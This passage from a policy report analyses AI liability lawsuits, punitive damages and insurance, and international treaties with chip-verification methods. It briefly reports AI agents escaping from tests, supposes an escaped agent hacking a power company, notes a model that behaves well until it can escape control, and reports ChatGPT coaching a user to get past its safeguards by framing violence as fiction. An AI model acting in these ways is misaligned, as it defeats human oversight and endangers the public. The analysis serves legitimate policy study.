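Public nuisance is mostly a claim for governments. The state must show that the defendant substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole public shares, such as health or safety. These claims have had mixed results. Paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to end a California case about lead paint in old houses, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. An AI developer facing a nuisance claim would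 presumably cite the Oklahoma decision.

### Where the main cases stand

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025) that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o in May 2024 and gave the model features that fostered emotional dependence. They bring seven claims, including design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Fifteen months later the case had not reached a verdict. A San Francisco court began coordinating twelve similar suits in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

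Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Two suits followed, one in state court over his mother's death and one in federal court for his estate. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the state one. He refused on April 13, reasoning that the state case would not resolve every claim, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. State and federal courts may therefore both judge Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT.

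The Tumbler Ridge suits may be the most important for AI policy, because OpenAI had a warning. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, and the shooter opened another. Survivors, families and witnesses have brought 37 claims, by Global News' count, and the provincial government is also suing. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

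OpenAI wants the American court to dismiss these cases so that courts in British Columbia can hear them. It argues that they depend on local policing, mental-health care, firearms rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This is a reasonable argument about where the evidence is, but OpenAI made the decision not to call the police, and its headquarters are in California. On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the shooter's chat logs secret and ordered their release on December 8, with some exceptions.

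In its *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The deception claim may be easier to prove because it concerns what OpenAI told the public and does not depend on tracing each injury to a design choice. The case moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint to keep the case in state court.

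Eight more states sued on October 14 with largely identical complaints. Bernard and Hendrix note that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel. The courts could easily disagree, and developers would then face conflicting judgments as well as differing statutes. The new suits also bear more directly on frontier risks, because they cite the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which could give a court its first chance to decide what a careful developer does to contain an agent.

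*Musk v. OpenAI*, the most famous AI trial of the year, did very little to set standards of conduct for AI developers. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused Sam Altman of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit. In January the judge thought a jury should decide whether Altman had made that promise (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*, 2026). Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial opened in April, which left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki. Neither claim required anyone to decide whether a model was dangerous or how a developer should test it. The trial was about who may profit from OpenAI, and nonprofit status does not by itself prevent a developer from releasing an unsafe model.

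### What a court can order

Compensatory damages cover what the plaintiff lost. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct. In California a plaintiff can get punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so a developer that made an honest but bad judgment about risk would not normally pay them.

An injunction can change a product directly. The Raines want a court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, give parents controls, end conversations about methods of self-harm, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Together these requirements would work like a small safety statute that applied to one company. A judge who granted them would have to supervise engineering decisions for years without technical staff, so the monitor might be the most useful of the requirements.

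Narrower orders are much easier to get. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge quickly ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI had already suspended the account, which made the order easy to accept. A plaintiff cannot get a comparable order against a danger that nobody has noticed yet.

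Most cases end in a settlement, which can contain anything the parties agree on. In January 2026 Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Google agreed to settle suits by families in Florida, Texas, New York and Colorado, including one by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. The companies did not publish the terms. Character.AI had already stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s, so the litigation may well have made children safer. But the settlements ended the best chance of an early appeal ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Attorneys general are better placed to set standards through settlements, because they can insist on public terms about conduct and return to court if the company breaks them.

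### Free speech and causation

Character.AI's lawyers argued that Garcia was suing over speech. They wanted her suit dismissed, as courts had dismissed earlier suits that blamed songs, films and video games for a death, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She let the product claims go ahead as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. She also kept the company's two founders in the case, which Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project consider especially notable. Founders can't pay for the damage a catastrophe would cause, but they have a strong reason to listen to their safety teams if they might be held personally liable.

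The speech defence looks strongest against an order that forbids a chatbot from discussing a subject, and weakest against duties that have little to do with content, such as securing the weights or containing an agent. It therefore matters less for frontier risks than for the current cases. The same is true of the federal law that shields social media platforms from claims over other people's posts, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers.

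Causation is a bigger obstacle. The plaintiff must show that the injury would probably not have happened without the developer's failure, or at least that the failure was a substantial factor in causing it. The developer can reply that the user made the decision. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

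When the user attacks someone else, the plaintiff also has to show that the developer should have foreseen the attack. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is harder to use for Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had found the attacker's account alarming enough to ban. California has a precedent for a similar duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

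But a chatbot company has far more users than a therapist has patients. Suppose it bans 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten belong to people who will attack somebody. If it reported every banned account, the police would get 10,000 reports for each real attacker, along with the private conversations of many people who were writing fiction or venting. A sensible duty would depend on how well the company can tell future attackers from other users, and a court would need evidence about the company's classifiers to determine that.

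Causation would be just as hard to prove after an attack with a biological weapon. The developer would argue that the attacker could have found everything online or used another model. Uplift studies address this argument, so a good one done before the attack could decide the case for either side.

### Harms too large to pay for

If a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. But a firm that can pay at most $1 trillion before going bankrupt has an expected liability of only 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, assuming that courts work perfectly and every victim wins. If the firm could remove the risk for $3 billion a year, the public would gain $7 billion a year, but the firm would lose $2 billion.

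Few companies are worth $1 trillion. A company worth $5 billion would face an expected loss of only $5 million a year from the same risk, so liability gives the weakest incentives to the firms with the least to lose. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no functioning court to sue in.

Nobody can collect damages after the worst AI outcomes. The law professor Gabriel Weil has the best-developed answer to this problem, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to award damages earlier, after accidents that could have been much worse. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that revealed a real chance of catastrophe, the developer would pay compensation for the harm and punitive damages for the risk it had taken, even without malice. Weil would also hold developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people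 who carry out abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and would require developers to carry insurance.

In the example above, ordinary liability does not cover $9 billion of expected harm a year. To make up for this, the punitive damages for each near miss would have to equal $9 billion divided by the yearly chance of a near miss.

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed each time | Can a firm with $1 trillion pay? |
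|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $900 billion | Only just |
| 0.5% | $1.8 trillion | No |

The scheme therefore works well for dangers that give plenty of warning, but it does little about a catastrophe that happens without smaller accidents first. Some people fear this kind of catastrophe from an AI system that behaves well until it can escape control.

The payment also depends on the assumed 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If the true chance were 0.01%, the right payment for a near miss in the first row would be $9 billion instead of $90 billion, and juries currently have no reliable way to determine which probability is correct. Weil could fairly reply that a rough estimate is better than the present system, which in effect charges developers nothing for most of the risk.

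American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensatory award. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, punitive damages of nine times that would be $90 million, a thousandth of the $90 billion in the table. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the court added that a jury may not award punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Payments for a disaster that never happened would be hard to reconcile with either decision. A legislature could explicitly authorise such payments, and would probably also have to drop the requirement of malice, but the constitutional limits would still apply.

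Developers might also hide near misses, because a company that expected to pay $90 billion for honestly reporting one would have a very strong reason not to report it. The scheme would need severe penalties for concealment and good protection for whistleblowers.

Compulsory insurance has a better chance of working soon. Suppose a $5 billion company had to carry $100 billion of cover. At a 0.1% yearly risk of a full payout, the insurer would expect to lose $100 million a year and would charge at least that much, which is 20 times the expected loss the company would otherwise bear. Before any accident happened, the insurer would want to see test results to set a price, and it could offer a discount for better safeguards.

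Insurers may be unable or unwilling to price a risk with no history. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. Legislatures can address this problem, as Congress did for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy private insurance and must also contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, for a total of about $16 billion. The pool gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. But $16 billion is less than 0.2% of $10 trillion, so insurance can extend liability to large accidents but not to the worst ones.

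### What lawsuits do to safety research

Discovery is one of the few ways for outsiders to see internal tests without the developer's consent. Lawyers can demand evaluation results, emails about launch dates and warnings from staff who wanted a delay. If the Raines are right that OpenAI compressed its testing of GPT-4o, the proof is probably in documents like these. Tobacco litigation put millions of internal documents into public archives, and researchers still use them.

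The Tumbler Ridge ruling shows how a court can release useful evidence without spreading dangerous information. Judge Corley refused a blanket seal but let the parties withhold conversations containing operational advice about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The magazine Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. Other developers can use the released logs to check whether their own models fail in the same way.

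The drawback is that a company can avoid creating embarrassing evidence by not looking for it. Court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025 describe a Meta study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. The plaintiffs allege that Meta ended the work and buried the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Whoever is right, company lawyers who follow the case will see that such findings can end up in front of a jury.

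Tumbler Ridge creates the same problem. OpenAI is in a difficult position partly because it monitored its users and noticed the shooter. If a court holds that a company must report what it notices, but that a company with no monitoring has no such duty, developers will have a reason to monitor less. The same applies to testing for dangerous capabilities, because once a test finds one, the developer is expected to act on it.

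Courts can limit this damage by asking what a company should have known as well as what it did know. Ignorance is then no longer a defence, and a developer that skipped standard tests is worse off than one that ran them and acted on the results. The federal rules of evidence also help, since a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective. A developer can therefore fix a model without admitting fault.

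A legislature could go further and protect certain safety reports from use in lawsuits. Congress did this for hospitals in 2005, so that staff could report errors to outside safety organisations without handing evidence to plaintiffs. Patients' lawyers can still obtain the original medical records. A similar rule for AI should protect the analysis that a developer shares with a testing body or with its rivals, but not the raw test results or the decision to launch. If it covered those too, a company could hide almost anything by calling it safety research.

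### Expert evidence and the standard of care

A jury can't tell on its own whether a developer tested a model properly, so both sides will bring experts. In federal court, the judge must check that an expert's method is reliable, for example by asking whether anyone has tested it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether other specialists accept it. Many AI evaluations would do badly on those questions. For example, if a red-teamer spends two weeks with a model and finds no way to extract weapons advice, nobody can say how likely it is that they missed a real weakness.

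Courts usually start from what the rest of the industry does. That would be a low standard at present, because developers choose their own tests and thresholds. But a whole industry can be negligent if it fails to take a cheap and effective precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios that would have picked up the forecast, even though few tug companies supplied them.

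Published safety frameworks help plaintiffs too. A company that promised a test and then skipped it will find it awkward to argue that the test was unnecessary. As under SB 53, though, developers benefit from making vague promises. A recognised public standard would remove that advantage and keep state courts from each inventing their own. A statutory duty of care would need such a standard just as much.

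### Safe harbours

Several proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they meet an approved standard. The policy analyst Dean Ball suggested in 2025 that governments license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from some claims when customers misuse their models. California's SB 813, introduced that year, took a similar approach, but the legislature did not pass it.

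A safe harbour would appeal to developers because they would know before a launch what counts as reasonable care. The public would benefit from testing before any harm occurs, instead of relying on damages afterwards. Developers would also have less incentive to avoid looking for risks, since they would have to run the tests to get the protection.

But full immunity would remove the legal incentive to do more than the auditor asks. Suppose a developer passes its audit in January and discovers a serious weakness in March. If the certificate lasts until December, fixing the weakness would cost money without reducing the developer's liability. Bullock's worry that auditors will compete to be lenient applies here too.

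Under a better version, courts would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless plaintiffs showed that the company misled the auditor or ignored a danger it learned about after certification. The certificate should lapse when the model changes substantially. Courts should still be able to issue injunctions, because they may need to stop a dangerous practice even if the company is not to blame for it.

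A safe harbour that shields audited developers from liability would give up more protection against everyday injuries than against catastrophes. Liability for a single death can make a developer bear most of the cost, and an audit focused on weapons and cyberattacks does little to test how a chatbot treats a depressed teenager. For a $10 trillion disaster, liability makes even a trillion-dollar firm bear only a tenth of the expected loss. Giving up part of that liability in return for a demanding audit could be a good trade, but only if the audit can detect the danger, which current tests have not been shown to do.

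## Making and verifying an international agreement

An international agreement could restrain both American and Chinese developers, which no national law or court can do. But neither government would accept limits on its own companies unless it could verify that the other was complying, and verification is the hardest part of any AI agreement.

### What exists now

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have signed it, but the treaty binds a state only after that state ratifies it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members. Parties must ensure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can choose how to deal with private companies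 and can exclude national security. The treaty does not limit models' capabilities or provide for inspectors.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members summarise evidence but cannot impose rules, and neither body deals with military AI. Government testing offices have a separate network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. Its members have run joint tests of models and agents. The summits that began at Bletchley Park produced declarations and company promises, but no binding duties for states.

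Talks between the United States and China matter most because those two countries produce most frontier models. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In New York on September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the New York talks did not cover chip export controls.

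At a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which nearly match. The American statement uses "super intelligence" throughout, but only because Trump prefers that name for AI in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications. In its account, China says they can jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. Trump, however, was still rejecting guardrails in public, a contrast that Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

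The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. So far the two governments have promised to talk and to warn each other, and neither has accepted any limit on its developers.

### From hotlines to a halt

An incident hotline is the least demanding agreement for states to make. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have already done, and broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. Over a hotline, Washington could explain within the hour and help the victim shut the agent out. Both governments would have to decide beforehand what counts as an incident and who answers. A hotline is not enough if one side refuses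 to talk, as China's defence minister did when the Pentagon called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before they need to.

Shared testing methods would require more cooperation, because states would have to agree on tasks, scoring and access to models. The World Internet Conference proposes that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that each can interpret and review the others' evidence. It also wants them to share incident reports, although fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Tests for weapons risks are awkward to share, because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains clues about how to build one. Rival states could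 probably agree on a method and keep their test questions secret.

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on red lines, or prohibitions, for AI by the end of 2026. Governments have not done so. In 2024, the United States and China set a small precedent by agreeing that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but that promise restrains only their own armed forces. A ban on models that can copy themselves across the internet would require far more, because every party would have to test its companies' models and persuade the others that the tests were honest.

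Limits on training compute are easier to state precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling frontier AI hardware. One of them, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and register the locations of chips. A state that accepted a cap would have to know who owns large numbers of AI chips on its territory and how they use them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start with the countries that make the chips. Members of its Secure Chips Agreement could sell chips with limited networking to states they would not trust with ordinary chips. OpenAI's leaders have suggested limiting capability instead of compute.

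The most demanding option is to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every cognitive task. Tens of thousands of people signed a call for such a ban in late 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, then published a treaty text that shows what a ban would involve.

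### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft sets three thresholds:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, as further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Between 10²² FLOP and those limits | Needs approval and monitoring |
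| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

The main limit on training compute is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods will get more out of the same compute. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from substantially improving models whose weights are already public.

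For a run that needs approval, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, would have to agree in writing before the run started. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. These rules would give each country a veto over medium-sized AI projects in the other and access to the training code of the other's companies. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but they would probably remember any clever ideas they read.

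The rules on chips use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing power. Anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Each state would have 120 days to gather these chips and submit a register of their locations and serial numbers. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴. This assumes that it works at half speed in a low-precision number format, performing about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

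The draft would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, which may be its most troubling provision. US courts have never settled whether the government can keep such research secret without violating the First Amendment. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

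Under the treaty, enforcement starts with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If these fail, a state may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other parties agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A state may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. The threat of force might deter a small country, but it is much less credible between the United States and China, because a strike on either could start a nuclear war.

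Another weakness of the draft treaty is that its Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, must approve every surprise inspection of a suspected site by consensus, so each country could block inspections of its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The draft treaty partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and see everything its technical staff collect.

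Whether such a treaty is worthwhile depends partly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, but more on how far the treaty would reduce that likelihood, after allowing for cheating and for any wars it might start. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it. If the treaty reduced that chance to 2%, almost any economic cost would be worth paying, but if secret projects kept it at 9%, the case would be much weaker. Verification therefore matters nearly as much as the size of the danger.

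### What a verifier has to find out

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four parts. A verifier must check that a developer has truthfully declared how it uses its chips, that the declared uses follow the rules, that nobody is using known data centres in undeclared ways, and that there are no hidden data centres.

A government that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time, unexplained work at a known site 90% of the time, and a hidden site 30% of the time. The government will build the hidden site, so the real detection rate is 30%.

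The remedy is to use several methods at once. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle be enough on its own: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. If each had an independent 30% chance of exposing the hidden site, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. But the layers aren't fully independent, since a state that can silence its engineers can also coach them for interviews.

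| Method | Ready? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Now | Forged papers and small resellers |
| Satellite images and power data | Now, for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
| Checking a chip's location by response time | In about a year | Cannot see chips that are switched off |
| On-site inspection | Now | Needs many people; shows little about past computations |
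| Recording devices and re-run computations | After more research | Evasion and measurement error |
| Security features in chips | Two to five years for robust versions | Both sides must trust the chip's designer |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Now | Small, loyal teams |

### Counting chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip as it came off the line. But China's own chip industry is growing, so a treaty would need inspectors there too.

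US export controls show how well a government can follow chips after their sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office behind June's order on Anthropic's models, requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China and many other destinations. A chip often passes from Nvidia to a company that builds servers, then to a distributor and one of many small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks on shipping documents as a weak safeguard, because smugglers can forge papers and hide who owns a company. Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote the paper, think these checks work best for confirming that American companies aren't selling directly to banned customers.

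Visiting the chips is more reliable, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly shipped the real servers away and filled the racks with dummies that had manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines actually run. They also suggest asking a customer at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which is hard to do if the chips are in another country.

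A cheaper method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds. The test fails if someone steals the key, and it can't locate chips stored in a warehouse. For a treaty, both countries would also have to trust the servers and the chip's software.

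Export controls need to cover computing power as well as hardware, because a company can rent chips abroad without importing any. A US rule that took effect on November 19 extends licensing to chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Officials will have to find out who a data centre's real customers are, which is harder than finding the chips.

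All of this depends on America's power over the chips it sells. A seller can refuse the next shipment to a customer who won't cooperate, but nobody has that power over chips that China makes for itself or America keeps at home. Still, better tracking could give China a reason to negotiate. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how customers use chips, governments could replace some broad export bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects export controls to be among the first uses of verification features built into chips.

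### Finding hidden data centres

Counting new chips does not locate the millions already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, but it used public information and searched just for large sites. Governments could do much better with tax records, building permits and spies, but the chips with no known owner could still supply a secret project.

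A large data centre is hard to hide because of its cooling equipment and power demand. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, warns that a state could power a much bigger secret site with a military nuclear reactor, so monitoring the electricity grid is not enough.

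Sites too small for satellites to detect could still exceed a strict treaty's compute limit. Ten thousand of the chips used in the earlier examples would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, which is 31 times the limit in MIRI's draft but far below Aguirre's cap. Verifying a low limit therefore depends on registers, police work and informants, while verifying a high one can rely largely on satellites.

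### Checking what the chips do

An inspector can't learn what chips have been computing by counting them. Nuclear inspectors can swab surfaces for traces of uranium, but as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that distinguish them. AI inspectors therefore need a record of the chips' computations that the operator can't falsify.

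One way to check a developer's account of a training run is to repeat part of the run. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and declares the code and data it used between them. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, re-runs them on computers that both sides trust, and checks that the results match. It then compares the total declared work with what the chips could have done, as estimated from power meters. If the chips in the example did 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the declared work accounts for only 2.5 × 10²⁵, the developer has to explain the difference.

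Measurement error limits this method. If the meters are accurate to within 10%, a developer could hide 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training at the site, which is three times MIRI's limit. Repeated runs of the same program on AI chips can also give slightly different results, and the developer might write code that passes the test while doing something else. Baker and colleagues list all three as research problems.

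Devices on network cables could provide a more direct record. Some would copy the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement that records traffic on the data centre's connection to the outside world. The record would give a verifier raw evidence to check against the operator's claims, but it can't show whether another data centre exists.

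Security features inside the chip could eventually provide the best evidence. "Secure boot" restricts a chip to approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. "Confidential Computing" lets two parties run an agreed program on data they keep secret from each other, so an inspector could test a model without seeing its weights. The UK's AISI has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

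But a treaty between rivals is much harder than a test between partners. Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to break current versions of the mechanisms. A 2024 estimate was that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and in November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since. China and America would also each worry that the other's chips contained a hidden switch.

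Until these tools work, the safest way to rule out forbidden training is to switch chips off and have inspectors watch them. Another possibility is to connect chips with slow cables, which are good enough for running many existing models but not for training large new ones. This works only while training needs much faster connections than running models does, and researchers are trying to make training work over slower connections.

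### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspections as deployable now but notes that they need a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. The strictest audits, designed to catch an operator who is deceiving the inspectors, are not yet feasible.

False alarms could also use up inspectors' time. The world had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged 2% of them each year, it would raise ten false alarms, and an alarm can't count as proof under a treaty that allows military strikes. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence gradually, first with a request for clarification, then with closer inspection or a temporary shutdown.

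Whistleblowers need no new technology and can expose any kind of violation. Their value depends on how many people know the secret. If 200 people work on a hidden project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. To raise the odds, MIRI's draft agreement would offer informants and their families asylum and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak. An authoritarian government can still deter informants by threatening relatives who stay behind.

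Verifying a ban on AI research depends especially on monitoring people, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but acknowledges that some are not ready and others may be undesirable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so a government could plausibly keep track of them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small group anywhere might develop a new idea.

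### When training gets cheaper

Reductions in the compute needed for training would undermine a treaty's compute limits, as they do the thresholds in statutes. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend that matches the threefold yearly fall assumed earlier. For a model that would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the table shows how many of the same chips could finish the training in 90 days and whether a verifier could find them.

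| Years from now | FLOP needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Could a verifier find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | Yes, probably by satellite |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | Close to the limit for satellites |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | Only with other evidence |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | Unclear |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 130 | Probably not |

The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the real site would be smaller still. A sudden breakthrough could shorten the timetable. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of progress by itself.

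Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of a treaty to fail. Monitoring declared data centres gets more expensive as the threshold falls, but it can still work because inspectors know where the chips are.

There are two main responses. MIRI would slow the trend by restricting research, despite the problems that brings. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a given capability forever, and would use verification to ensure that governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before those models spread. The second response seems more realistic for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where better software security or faster vaccines could help. It does much less to address the risk of a superintelligence escaping control, since there may be no defence to prepare.

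Limits on training also won't be enough if existing models can themselves do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 could not. If that stops being true, a verifier will have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic has called for a wait before more capable models help to improve their successors, which suggests that the assumption won't hold for long.

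### Lessons from other weapons

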